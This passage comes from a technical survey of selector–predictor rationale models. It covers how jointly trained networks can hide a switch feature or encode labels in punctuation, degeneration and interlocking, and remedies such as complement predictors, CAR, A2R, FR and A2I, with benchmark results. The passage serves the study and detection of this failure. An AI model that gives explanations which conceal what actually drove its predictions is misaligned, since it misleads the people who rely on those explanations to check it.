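4. For a case outside the chosen cell, the mask and the prediction are the same as before, and so is the loss.
5. For a case inside the cell, the predictor knows the cell but not the exact value. By the second condition, the exact value does not matter, so the prediction is unchanged. The selector keeps one feature fewer, and the loss falls by λ.

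The average loss therefore falls by λ times the probability of the chosen cell. In the drug example, the selector can show dose and weight for everyone, and age only for adults. The predictor uses the children's formula whenever age is missing, and its predictions are as good as if it were given everyone's age.

The first step ensures that a blank has only one meaning. If the original selector sometimes hid X_i for other reasons, the predictor could confuse these cases with those in the chosen cell. Ellinson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that λ is small enough for the intended selector to keep every important feature. With a larger λ, an honest selector would also drop relevant features that improve the prediction by less than the penalty for including them. A missing feature is thus not always a sign of encoding. However, dropping a feature to reduce the penalty makes the prediction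 slightly worse, whereas hiding a switch with a code does not reduce accuracy.

Like the others, this code works only if the predictor can tell which features are hidden. Ellinson and colleagues therefore replace hidden features with random values in their method.

### How often a model can hide a switch

The construction works with any cell, and the largest one gives the highest rate of hiding. If the cells cover the whole range of a switch feature, some selector–predictor pair has a lower training loss than the intended pair and hides the feature at a rate equal to the probability of the feature's largest cell (Corollary A.2). X11 is negative in half of all cases and positive in the other half, so the rate is 50 per cent.

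For S1, this gives a solution between the honest selection and the one in Lemma 2:

| Selection on S1 | Features if X11 < 0 | Features if X11 ≥ 0 | Average penalty at λ = 0.1 | How often X11 is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | never |
| Theorem A.1, hiding X11 when it is positive | 3 | 4 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Lemma 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.30 | always |

All three give equally accurate predictions. The table also shows why 50 per cent is not an upper limit. On S1, the branches use different features, so the selector can hide X11 on both sides and save more. Ellinson and colleagues call 50 per cent a lower bound, but this applies to the highest rate that encoding can achieve, and a trained model may hide the switch less often.

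The rate can also reach 100 per cent in the ice-cream example, even though temperature is the only feature that matters there. The construction hides the temperature on warm days and shows it on cold ones, so a non-empty mask is enough for the predictor to identify a cold day. The selector could show the day of the week on cold days instead, and the objective would not favour either choice because the penalty and accuracy would be the same.

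As Ellinson and colleagues stress, the corollary proves only that such a pair exists, and training may not find it. The evidence is mixed. In their experiments, INVASE identified X11 as important in only about 51 per cent of cases, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that TabNet selected it in about 99 per cent on Syn4 and Syn5. A rate near one half fits the construction but does not prove that a model uses it. Proof would also require the hidden cases to lie mostly on one side of zero.

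Real switches are often less evenly balanced than X11. Suppose troponin is normal in 90 per cent of the patients in a hospital's records, and only the distinction between normal and abnormal matters. At λ = 0.1, hiding it in the normal cases reduces the average penalty by 0.09, while hiding it in the abnormal cases reduces it by only 0.01. Of these two options, the objective therefore favours a model that shows troponin only when it is abnormal. The normal results affect the predictions just as much, but for nine patients out of ten the screen would not show that the model had used troponin. A doctor would probably still find it natural to see only abnormal results, since those are the ones people usually mention.

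## How text models settle on uninformative words, and what has been tried against it

A selector that hides a switch still shows features relevant to the label. In text models, the selector sometimes does worse and picks something uninformative, such as a single comma to explain why a beer review is negative. Text researchers call this degeneration. Most of their remedies change either what the predictor learns from or how the selector is rewarded for an accurate prediction.

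### Punctuation and colour words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use "degeneration" for cases where the rationale encodes the label in trivial details such as punctuation and position. In their example, a selector keeps a full stop when a review is positive and a comma when it is negative. Almost every review contains both marks, so neither is evidence of sentiment, but the predictor can learn which label each mark stands for.

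In the one-pixel code for digits, the position of the kept pixel gave the answer, whereas here the kept word itself is the signal. Hiding the mask from the predictor does not prevent this, because the code would still work if a developer deleted the blanks and gave the predictor only the selected words.

Trained models do produce such rationales. Liu, Niu and colleagues show a review that calls a beer "murky, semi-opaque honey" and rates its appearance as positive. The model selected only a full stop and still predicted the label correctly. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a single hyphen was the whole rationale for a negative verdict on a beer's smell. Liu, Niu and colleagues say they cherry-picked their example, so these cases show that the failure happens but not how often.

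Yu, Chang and colleagues designed an experiment to provoke co-adaptation in the text model of Lei and colleagues, which later papers call RNP. They cut out the part of each beer review that describes appearance, which reviewers often introduce with "appearance:" or "a:". Reviews with an appearance score above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale counted as positive. Training penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20 per cent of the words.

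RNP tended to select colours. One reviewer praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but RNP kept only "dark-brown/black color". Since most of these reviews begin with the colour, the selector can nearly always find a colour word. Yu, Chang and colleagues suggest that the selector and predictor can come to use some colours to signal a positive review and others a negative one. RNP's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for a model that read the full text. Their own method reached 80.4 per cent and selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

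The evidence for a code is indirect here, because a colour can indicate how good a beer looks ("washed out yellow" is unfavourable) and Yu, Chang and colleagues did not test the selected words on a separate predictor. RNP was also six points less accurate than the full-text model, so a developer who compared the two would have had some warning. Yu, Chang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a code that generalises poorly to new reviews.

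RNP's original results looked much better, with 96.3 per cent of the selected words in the right sentences. One reason may be that Lei and colleagues trained it on numerical ratings, which give the selector more feedback than binary labels. Yu, Chang and colleagues rebuilt RNP and let it select 10 per cent of the words. When they trained it on numerical ratings, 90.1 per cent of its selections matched the annotations, compared with 86.1 per cent when they trained it on binary labels.

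### A third network for the unselected words

If the selector keeps only a comma, all the words that express an opinion are left over. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words that the selector did not keep. Training then adjusts the selector to minimise

L_p + λ_g · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties for length and for breaks

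L_p is the predictor's loss on the selected words, and L_c is the complement predictor's loss on the rest. The middle term is zero only if the leftover words predict the label worse than the selected ones by at least a margin h. If the selector encodes the label in punctuation, the opinion words are left for the complement predictor, so L_c is low and the middle term penalizes the selector.

This also works against codes based on position. The complement predictor receives the text with gaps where the selected words were, so it can recover the mask as easily as the predictor can. If the mask alone reveals the label, L_c falls to the level of L_p and the selector's penalty equals the full margin.

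Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a selection minimises this objective if it predicts the label as well as the full text does, leaves little evidence for the label in the remaining text, and is short and connected. The theorem does not apply when no such selection exists. For example, a selection of eight words cannot cover a review's dozen separate complaints, so the selector has to trade one requirement against another.

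They also tested a selector that receives a label as an extra input. A classifier first reads the full text and predicts the label, and the selector then looks for words to justify it. This makes a code very easy to learn, because the selector no longer has to work out what to encode. For the appearance reviews, with about eight words selected from each, they measured how well separate predictors did on the selected words and on the rest:

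| Model | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| RNP | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RNP with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A model that read the full text reached 87.1 per cent accuracy, and the selector with a predicted label came within 0.1 points of this. Predictions from the words it left behind were still 85.8 per cent accurate, higher than for the words left behind by a random selection. The selector had therefore removed less of the evidence than chance would have. Although the predictor used only the selected words, its accuracy came mostly from the classifier that had read the whole review.

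The complement predictor removed much of this problem but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It did little for plain RNP, and 73.6 per cent is still far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two people who read only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly in 58.0 per cent of cases, compared with 63.5 per cent for RNP. They judged the remaining text insufficient in 54.0 per cent of cases, up from 43.5 per cent.

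### Interlocking

Joint training can also get stuck on poor words without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, explains this with a text of two sentences, of which the selector may keep one. The first sentence is the better evidence. Suppose that the selector happens to start by always keeping the second, and the predictor learns to use that one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues give example payoffs, where a payoff is the negative of the loss and both networks receive the same amount:

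| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1, when both networks use the first sentence. If both use the second, they get −2, but neither can improve alone. A selector that switches to the first sentence gets −10, because the predictor has never learned to use it. A predictor that switches gets −20, because the selector keeps sending the second sentence. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither network gains by changing its choice alone.

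Gradual changes do not help either. Suppose the selector keeps the first sentence with probability π and the second otherwise, and the predictor can fit only one of them. The average loss is 10π + 2(1 − π) if it fits the second sentence and π + 20(1 − π) if it fits the first. The lower of the two is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient training moves toward lower loss, so it stays at π = 0.

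Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has this concave shape in general. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. Using the best predictor for each selector gives the minimum of these linear functions, which is a concave curve with its low points at the ends. A predictor that could fit both sentences would flatten the curve, but it has to receive the first sentence often enough to learn it.

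Interlocking and encoding need different remedies. In the two-sentence example of interlocking, the selector always keeps the second sentence, so the mask contains no information about the label, and the predictor uses the sentence's content. The trapped model scores worse on the training objective than it would with a better selection, whereas the one-feature code from Lemma 1 is optimal. Restarting training or using a better optimiser may therefore free a model from interlocking, but may also bring it closer to a code.

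In practice, the two can occur together, with a trap like interlocking developing into a code. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the hyphen code began when a selector picked hyphens from some negative reviews by chance and the predictor overfitted to them.

### Learning from a softer selection

A2R, the remedy proposed by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, gives the selector a different training signal. The selector assigns each word or sentence an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. One predictor receives the whole text, with each part counted according to its weight. A second predictor receives only the parts with the largest weights, with the rest blanked out, as in RNP.

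The selector learns only through the attention predictor, by minimizing that predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Because every sentence has some weight, the attention predictor gets some training on all of them, and the selector can learn that the first sentence would be better. After training, developers keep only the other predictor, so the final prediction still comes from the selected words alone.

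Attention alone would not be a good explanation. The predictor can use both sentences, so attention may give the worse one the larger weight. The penalty for disagreement is meant to prevent this by favouring weights that also work as a hard selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the attention objective has no traps of the kind described above, but only under fairly strong assumptions about how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

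These assumptions do not cover a further weakness. In the implementation, the attention predictor first runs a recurrent network over the entire text, then applies the weights to the network's internal states. The state at a full stop can summarise the whole review, so a large weight there may give an accurate prediction even though the full stop itself is useless to the other predictor. Only the penalty for disagreement works against this, and the two predictors could also agree through a code.

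To test A2R, Yu, Zhang and colleagues created interlocking. The task was to judge a beer's aroma or palate, but they first trained the predictor on the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. In another test, they put a comma or a full stop before the opening sentence, choosing the punctuation to match the label in up to 80 per cent of cases. The F1 score in the table measures agreement with human annotators as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected words that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model selected).

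| Test | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 rounds on first sentence | 76.8% | 11.0 | 80.0% | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 rounds on first sentence | 77.3% | 5.5 | 82.8% | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 rounds on first sentence | 75.6% | 0.6 | 76.7% | 0.6 |
| Aroma, punctuation matching in 80% | 83.3% | 3.4 | 85.8% | 53.2 |

In the punctuation test, RNP selected the opening sentence in 99.9 per cent of reviews. Almost none of the words it selected were about aroma, yet its accuracy was only 2.5 points below A2R's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably think the two models were similar.

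A2R failed on palate after 20 rounds. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then switched off the penalty for disagreement, so that the selector learned from soft attention alone, but the model still chose the opening sentence in 97.3 per cent of reviews. They suspect that the badly overfitted predictor had become so confident that its gradients were close to zero.

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, and made no real difference for appearance. On film reviews, it raised F1 from 24.1 to 34.9. Liu, Wang and colleagues had less success when they rebuilt A2R to select single words instead of sentences. Their version beat RNP on aroma (63.2 against 58.1) but scored lower on palate (57.4 against 65.5) and on hotel locations (43.1 against 47.1). The gains may depend on selecting whole sentences, where there are far fewer choices.

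### Searching the opposite class for the same words

A full stop is poor evidence for a positive review because negative reviews contain full stops too. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, turn this into a training method, called CAR. For the positive class, it has three parts:

1. One selector picks words from positive reviews as evidence that they are positive.
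2. A second selector picks words from negative reviews and tries to make them look like the first selector's choices.
3. A discriminator, which takes the predictor's place, judges whether a selection came from a positive or a negative review.

The first selector, which picks words from positive reviews, does well only if the second, which picks from negative ones, cannot match its choices. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones. The second selector can then pick it in at most 5 per cent of its cases, so the word is a useful choice for the first. If the first selector picks full stops instead, the second can do the same in nearly every negative review, and the discriminator cannot use them to tell the two classes apart. The negative class has its own two selectors and discriminator.

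Chang and colleagues conclude that CAR "will not suffer from degeneration". Their proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words and assumes that words occur independently of each other and that selectors pick them independently. These assumptions exclude codes based on word order or word combinations. The argument probably extends to many of those codes, since a selector for negative reviews could also learn to pick the first word or every third comma. But the argument requires the imitating selector to be good enough to find the pattern, which no proof can guarantee for a trained network.

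In tests by Chang and colleagues, with about 10 per cent of the words selected, CAR agreed with annotators better than RNP did on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. F1 rose from 56.2 to 59.9 for the appearance of beer, but fell from 57.3 to 40.1 for aroma. They suggest that annotators often marked mixed opinions about aroma, whereas CAR selects only words that favour one side. A low F1 score can therefore also reflect a difference between what the model was designed to select and what the annotators marked.

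CAR can also select evidence against a label. From one positive beer review, it selected "frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the label and "really light body like water" as evidence against it. The second phrase isn't about appearance, the aspect being judged, but a reader can at least see what the model treats as negative.

### Sharing an encoder, slowing the predictor and adding noise

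Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that RNP's predictor learns faster than its selector, so it can fit whatever words the selector chooses before the selector has learned to choose well. They varied the two learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and RNP's rationales were best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. DR, a 2023 method, is based on using different rates for the two parts. Using different rates is easy to try, but it does not change the objective, so a code would still score just as well.

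Their method, FR, uses one encoder, the large network that turns words into internal representations, for both the selector and the predictor. The encoder first reads the full text, and a small linear layer uses the representations to select words. The same encoder then reads the selected words, and another linear layer predicts the label. The predictor can no longer learn faster than the selector, because the two share most of their parameters.

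Liu, Wang and colleagues go further and argue that in an ideal FR model, all uninformative rationales get the same representation. The predictor would then have to give them all the same label, and a punctuation code would be impossible. They define a word as uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged. The argument has five steps:

1. An ideal model predicts the true probabilities, so adding an uninformative word to a text does not change its prediction.
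2. Since the prediction is the same, the selector must have made the same choice among the original words.
3. Since the choice is the same, the encoder must have given those words the same representations.
4. A recurrent encoder reads one word after another and updates an internal state. If the later words keep their representations, the uninformative word cannot have changed the state.
5. A rationale of only uninformative words therefore leaves the encoder in the same state, whatever the words are.

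The first step is sound, but the second does not follow, because two different selections can lead to the same prediction. For example, if the selector marks positive reviews by keeping a full stop, adding another may change which one it keeps, while the prediction remains positive. The third step does not follow either, because a linear layer can produce the same yes or no from many different representations. The fourth step, from equal outputs to equal states, is valid only if different states never give the same output.

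The conclusion is also false for shared encoders in general. A single encoder can represent the sentiment of a full review and also give "." and "," different representations when it receives them alone. Two linear layers can then write and read the punctuation code, and the model is as accurate as an ideal one. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only idealised models, but the counterexample applies to those too.

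FR nevertheless did well in their experiments. When the models selected roughly as many words as annotators had marked, FR's F1 scores were 82.8 for appearance, 73.4 for aroma and 67.0 for palate, against 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 for RNP. FR also recovered in the test where A2R had failed completely, with an F1 score of 52.9 for palate after 20 rounds of training on the wrong sentence.

In a further test, they planted a code. Before joint training, they taught the selector to keep the first word of a review if the label was positive and to drop it if the label was negative. They stopped when it did this correctly for a given share of reviews:

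| Success of the planted code | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | FR accuracy | FR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| About 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| About 76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

RNP predicted as accurately when its rationales had an F1 score of 8.8 as when they had one of 43.9. This is perhaps the clearest case in the text literature of accuracy staying high while the rationale becomes useless. The planted code affected FR much less, but FR's F1 score also fell as the code became stronger, which would not happen if the predictor could not distinguish between uninformative words.

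In 2023, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown proposed noise injection, which adds noise to the selected words before the predictor receives them. A code that depends on one comma should be less reliable when other words appear at random, while a phrase such as "stale cereal grains" is still recognisable. Results were uneven in a later comparison by Liu, Niu and colleagues. With 10 per cent of the words selected, noise injection had a higher F1 than RNP for appearance (56.2 against 48.8) but a considerably lower F1 for palate (46.2 against 58.7).

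### When selection creates the correlation

Some text models pick irrelevant words because the dataset is misleading. If most negative reviews in a dataset happen to mention a certain brewery, any classifier may learn to rely on its name. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to look for such shortcuts, in which a language model proposes surface patterns from the training texts and writes each one as a true-or-false test that applies to any text. Such tests on full reviews cannot find a punctuation code, because full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews and correlate with the label only among the selected words.

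Liu, Niu and colleagues claim that selection can create such a correlation even in clean data. They tested this on beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had removed the known misleading correlations. In one experiment, they trained a selector without using the labels, so it picked an essentially random 10 per cent of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts was right on only about 58 per cent of the same fragments, so they evidently contained little sentiment.

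The experiment shows how readily a predictor fits meaningless words, but it is weaker evidence on whether selection creates a lasting correlation. The predictor did not do well on new reviews, so memorisation probably accounts for much of the 95 per cent. A code that the selector and predictor share, like the planted one above, also works on new reviews. Such a code may still begin with memorised fragments, because they give the selector false feedback about which words are useful.

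The second piece of evidence is an attack on the predictor. Another network, the attacker, is trained to select words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and the predictor will label it positive. The attack is much harder if the predictor relies on real praise, because the attacker then has to find praise in a negative review. The attacker resembles CAR's imitating selector, but it can be added to any model that has a predictor.

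Against RNP, the attacks succeeded at a high rate on all three beer aspects, but some of those successes may not have involved a meaningless code. Many reviewers like a beer's appearance and dislike its taste, so the attacker can sometimes flip the label with a real opinion about another aspect. In that case the predictor's fault would be judging the wrong aspect, not relying on a meaningless code.

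A remedy called A2I builds on this attack. While the selector and predictor train as usual, the predictor is also trained to answer 50:50 whenever it receives the attacker's words. The predictor unlearns the link between the full stop and the positive label, so the selector no longer benefits from choosing full stops. After this training, the attacks succeeded about half the time, as they would if the predictor answered at random.

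One might worry that the predictor also unlearns real evidence, because the attacker can pick true praise from a mixed review. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate what happens to a phrase that occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and a share P₂ of negative ones. If the selector always shows it in the positive reviews and the attacker in the negative ones, the predictor settles on a probability of

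1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

that the review is positive. As long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews, this is 0.75 or more, so the predicted class is still right. For a phrase in 60 per cent of positive and 20 per cent of negative reviews, it is 0.875. Without the attacker, the predictor would receive this phrase only from positive reviews and would be certain. The probabilities therefore depend partly on the remedy, which would matter to the doctor who reads a risk of 30 per cent and takes the number literally.

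The following F1 scores are for beer reviews with about 10 per cent of the words selected:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Noise injection | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 |
| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| RNP with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| FR with A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |

A2I improved RNP in all nine beer settings that Liu, Niu and colleagues tried, by up to 9.0 points, and by 13.6 points on hotel service. It also improved FR by up to 6.9 points. If FR's predictor ignored uninformative words, A2I should have had little to add. FR's lead over RNP was only 0.5 to 2.0 points in this setting, much smaller than in FR's own paper, where the models selected more words.

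The size of these gains is uncertain, because all the text experiments used a single random seed. On graph data, where Liu, Niu and colleagues averaged five runs, A2I raised RNP's F1 score from 36.4 to 40.0 on one dataset and from 43.2 to 44.6 on another. The standard deviations were between 2.5 and 3.8 points, so only the first gain is larger than the usual variation between runs, and only slightly.

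When Liu, Niu and colleagues replaced FR's recurrent network with BERT, a larger pretrained language model from 2018, F1 for appearance dropped from 50.8 to 26.4, and A2I raised it only to 33.6. This is possibly because a network that represents the full review better is also better at passing on the answer. But on film reviews, Yu, Zhang and colleagues list a higher F1 for RNP with BERT (32.2) than for their own version without it (24.1), so the drop is far from a general rule.

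Liu, Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and had it state the label and quote its evidence. It scored higher than A2I on appearance, with an F1 of 60.2, but lower on aroma (59.8) and palate (50.4). Current language models would probably do much better. However, a language model reads the whole review, so its answer need not depend on the words it quotes.

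### Changing the reward, or classifying from the full text

The remedies so far still reward the selector for words from which a predictor can guess the label, but two further methods drop this reward. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) proposes judging a selection by how much removing it changes what the remaining words imply about the label. Removing a full stop, or a word that merely correlates with the label, does not change this, so the selector gains nothing from choosing it. The paper reports an improvement of up to 10.4 per cent in agreement with annotators over recent methods that use the usual reward. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) replaces the prediction loss with the norm, or length, of the representation that a network computes from the selected words. Neither criterion directly rewards the selector for a code that only a cooperating predictor could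 read.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, change the predictor's role instead. They use a single model, which reads the full text and outputs both the label and a score for every word, separately for each class. Training the word scores takes three steps:

1. The scores produce two altered texts. One keeps the highly scored words and fades out the rest, and the other does the opposite.
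2. The same model classifies both texts.
3. Training changes the scores so that the model finds the label in the first text and not in the second.

The model learns to classify only from complete texts, not from the altered ones, so training doesn't teach it that a lone full stop means "positive". This removes the feedback that both interlocking and encoding need. The second altered text serves the same purpose as the complement predictor's input in the method of Yu, Chang and colleagues.

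Brinner and Zarrieß tested the model on film reviews and on 954 scientific papers about invasive species, where the task was to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. The table gives the F1 score for classification and the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the word scores agree with annotators at all possible cut-offs:

| Method | Papers: classification | Papers: agreement | Films: classification | Films: agreement |
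|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.220 | – | 0.316 |
| RNP | 0.753 | 0.272 | 0.930 | 0.516 |
| With complement predictor | 0.703 | 0.287 | 0.955 | 0.458 |
| CAR | – | 0.314 | – | 0.384 |
| A2R | 0.654 | 0.268 | 0.955 | 0.474 |
| A2R with noise injection | 0.618 | 0.258 | 0.950 | 0.483 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.975 | 0.567 |

On the film reviews, every older remedy matched the annotators' choices less closely than plain RNP did. On the scientific papers, the jointly trained models were barely better than random scores, apart from CAR, which can give separate evidence for each hypothesis. Brinner and Zarrieß ran these comparisons and may have tuned their own model more carefully, but the results suggest that gains on beer reviews do not carry over easily to other texts.

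Brinner and Zarrieß's method predicts the label from the full text, so a word with a low score can still affect the prediction. The model therefore loses the property that made selector–predictor models attractive, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected words. The scores are closer to an explanation of a finished classifier, although the model computes them in the same pass as the label. Brinner and Zarrieß also concede that optimising an input for a given network can produce meaningless patterns. They expect fewer of them here because the model has to learn word scores that work across many texts.

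The idea behind the complement predictor has also become a common way to test rationales after training. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) compares a classifier's performance on whole posts, on the rationale alone and on everything except the rationale. A large drop when the rationale is removed indicates that it contained important evidence. Good performance on the rationale alone is harder to interpret, because a jointly trained predictor may have learned to infer the label from the selector's choice of words, even when the words themselves are uninformative.

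## Checking a model on data whose relevant features are known

The experiments on reviews mostly judged a rationale by comparing it with words that people had marked. But annotators mark what looks like evidence to them, which may differ from what the label depends on, and a table of lab values usually has no marks. Developers can avoid both problems by generating the labels with a known rule, because the rule also determines which features are relevant in each case.

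### The procedure and its measures

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the inputs, either by drawing random numbers or by taking real records without their labels.
2. Write a rule that generates the label from a few of the features, including a switch that determines which of the others matter.
3. Generate a label for every case with this rule.
4. Train the selector and predictor on some of the cases.
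5. Run the trained model on the remaining cases and compare each mask with the features that the rule used for that case.

Jethani et al., Oosterhuis et al. and Ellinson et al. all used the benchmark with eleven independent features, training on 10,000 cases and testing on 10,000. Of Syn1 to Syn6, only Syn4 to Syn6 have a switch, X11, which belongs in every mask for those three datasets.

The true positive rate is the share of a case's relevant features that the selector keeps. The false discovery rate is the share of the features it keeps that are irrelevant. F1 combines the two as before, with the true positive rate as recall and one minus the false discovery rate as precision. The detection rate for the switch is the share of cases in which the mask includes the switch.

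Here are four made-up cases from Syn4:

| X11 | Relevant | Selected | True positive rate | False discovery rate | F1 | Switch shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | X1, X2, X11 | X1, X2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.80 | no |
| Negative | X1, X2, X11 | X1, X2, X11 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Positive | X3 to X6, X11 | X3 to X6 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.89 | no |
| Positive | X3 to X6, X11 | X3, X4, X5, X7, X11 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | yes |

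The selector averages a true positive rate of 82 per cent, a false discovery rate of 5 per cent and an F1 of 0.87, even though it left out the switch, X11, in half of the cases. A selector that always left out X11 but selected all the other relevant features, and only those, would have a false discovery rate of zero and a true positive rate of 73 per cent on Syn4 and Syn5 and 80 per cent on Syn6. The detection rate for the switch therefore needs a separate line in the results.

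### How often jointly trained models show the switch

Jethani and colleagues trained three joint models on the datasets with a switch. For each model they tried seven values of the penalty λ, or of the limit k for L2X, and kept the most accurate version:

| Model | X11 shown, Syn4 | X11 shown, Syn5 | X11 shown, Syn6 | Accuracy, Syn4 | Accuracy, Syn5 | Accuracy, Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
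| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% | 71.3% | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% | 71.0% | 71.2% | 80.6% |
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 76.7% |

REAL-X, a model whose predictor does not learn from the selector's masks, selected the switch feature, X11, in every case. Its accuracies on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 were 70.1, 71.5 and 79.6 per cent. INVASE and BASE-X were about one percentage point more accurate on Syn4 and Syn6 and roughly equal on Syn5, while L2X was less accurate on all three. A developer who compared only accuracy would probably have chosen INVASE or BASE-X, which leave out X11.

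The false discovery rate didn't reveal the problem either, since at most 3.1 per cent of the features that INVASE and BASE-X selected were irrelevant. Their true positive rates did fall short of 100 per cent, mostly because they left out X11. Every case in Syn6 has five relevant features, so leaving out X11 lowers the true positive rate for that case by 20 points. INVASE left it out in 62.4 per cent of cases, which accounts for 12.5 of its 13.7-point shortfall. For BASE-X, X11 accounts for 14.6 of 16.5 points. L2X fell short by 19 points, of which only 7.7 came from X11, so it also missed many of the other relevant features.

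L2X always selects a fixed number of features, k, so its detection rate for X11 has to be compared with chance. On Syn4 and Syn5, the most accurate setting was k = 4. Four features picked at random from the eleven would include X11 36 per cent of the time, which is more often than L2X did. On Syn6, where k was 5, L2X selected X11 in 61.5 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent by chance. Each branch of Syn6 uses four features, which left the fifth place free for X11.

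Lemma 2 implies a rate of zero, but INVASE's rates are around 40 per cent, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimisation. If they are right, the rates depend partly on how far training got, and a longer or better run could lower them.

### Why one half is a telling rate

Ellinson and colleagues trained each model 20 times on each dataset. Across the three datasets with a switch, the median detection rate was about 51 per cent for INVASE and about 58 per cent for L2X. In a separate rerun on Syn4 and Syn5, Oosterhuis and colleagues obtained 56 and 41 per cent for INVASE, and 57 and 51 per cent for L2X. The rate evidently depends on the training set-up. Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.15 to 0.2 for INVASE, whereas Ellinson and colleagues used 0.1. A higher penalty increases the benefit of hiding a feature, which may explain part of the difference, though the networks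 and training times also differed.

Yoon and colleagues concluded from synthetic and real data that their method, INVASE, significantly outperforms earlier ones. It also scored well on the usual measures when Ellinson and colleagues tested it on Syn4 to Syn6. Its median true positive rates were 90, 83 and 90 per cent, and its false discovery rates were 4, 1 and 9 per cent. But when INVASE missed a relevant feature, it was almost always X11, which determines which other features matter. When Ellinson and colleagues added X11 by hand to every mask that lacked it, the true positive rates rose to 99.9, 99.8 and 99.9 per cent.

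The true positive rates also suggest in which cases INVASE hid X11. On Syn4 and Syn5, hiding X11 lowers the true positive rate for a case by a third when X11 is negative and by a fifth when it is positive. A selector that hid X11 in a random half of all cases would have an overall rate of about 87 per cent on both datasets. The rate would be 90 per cent if it hid X11 only when positive, and 83 per cent if only when negative. INVASE's median rates were 90 per cent on Syn4 and 83 per cent on Syn5. In a typical run, it therefore probably hid X11 on one side of zero and showed it on the other, as in the construction behind Theorem A.1. A direct count of hidden cases on each side would be better evidence than this inference from medians.

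L2X's rate of 58 per cent is less informative. Ellinson and colleagues set k to 5 on these datasets, so a random mask would include X11 45 per cent of the time. On Syn4, L2X had a true positive rate of 44 per cent and a false discovery rate of 65 per cent, compared with 45 and 64 per cent for random masks of five features. L2X had apparently learned almost nothing about relevance there, so this result is weak evidence about whether it hides switches.

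### More data helps one model and not the other

If hiding the switch were a result of too little data, more cases should cure it. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test once per dataset with a million training cases. The table gives true positive rates:

| Dataset | INVASE, 10,000 cases | INVASE, 1,000,000 cases | L2X, 10,000 cases | L2X, 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
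| Syn2 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Syn3 | 91% | 100% | 43% | 85% |
| Syn4 | 90% | 90% | 44% | 83% |
| Syn5 | 83% | 84% | 53% | 90% |
| Syn6 | 90% | 90% | 53% | 91% |

L2X improved greatly, so its earlier results mostly reflected a lack of data. INVASE closed its gap on Syn3, which has no switch, but barely changed on the three datasets that have one. This is consistent with the objective, rather than a lack of data, keeping X11 out of the mask.

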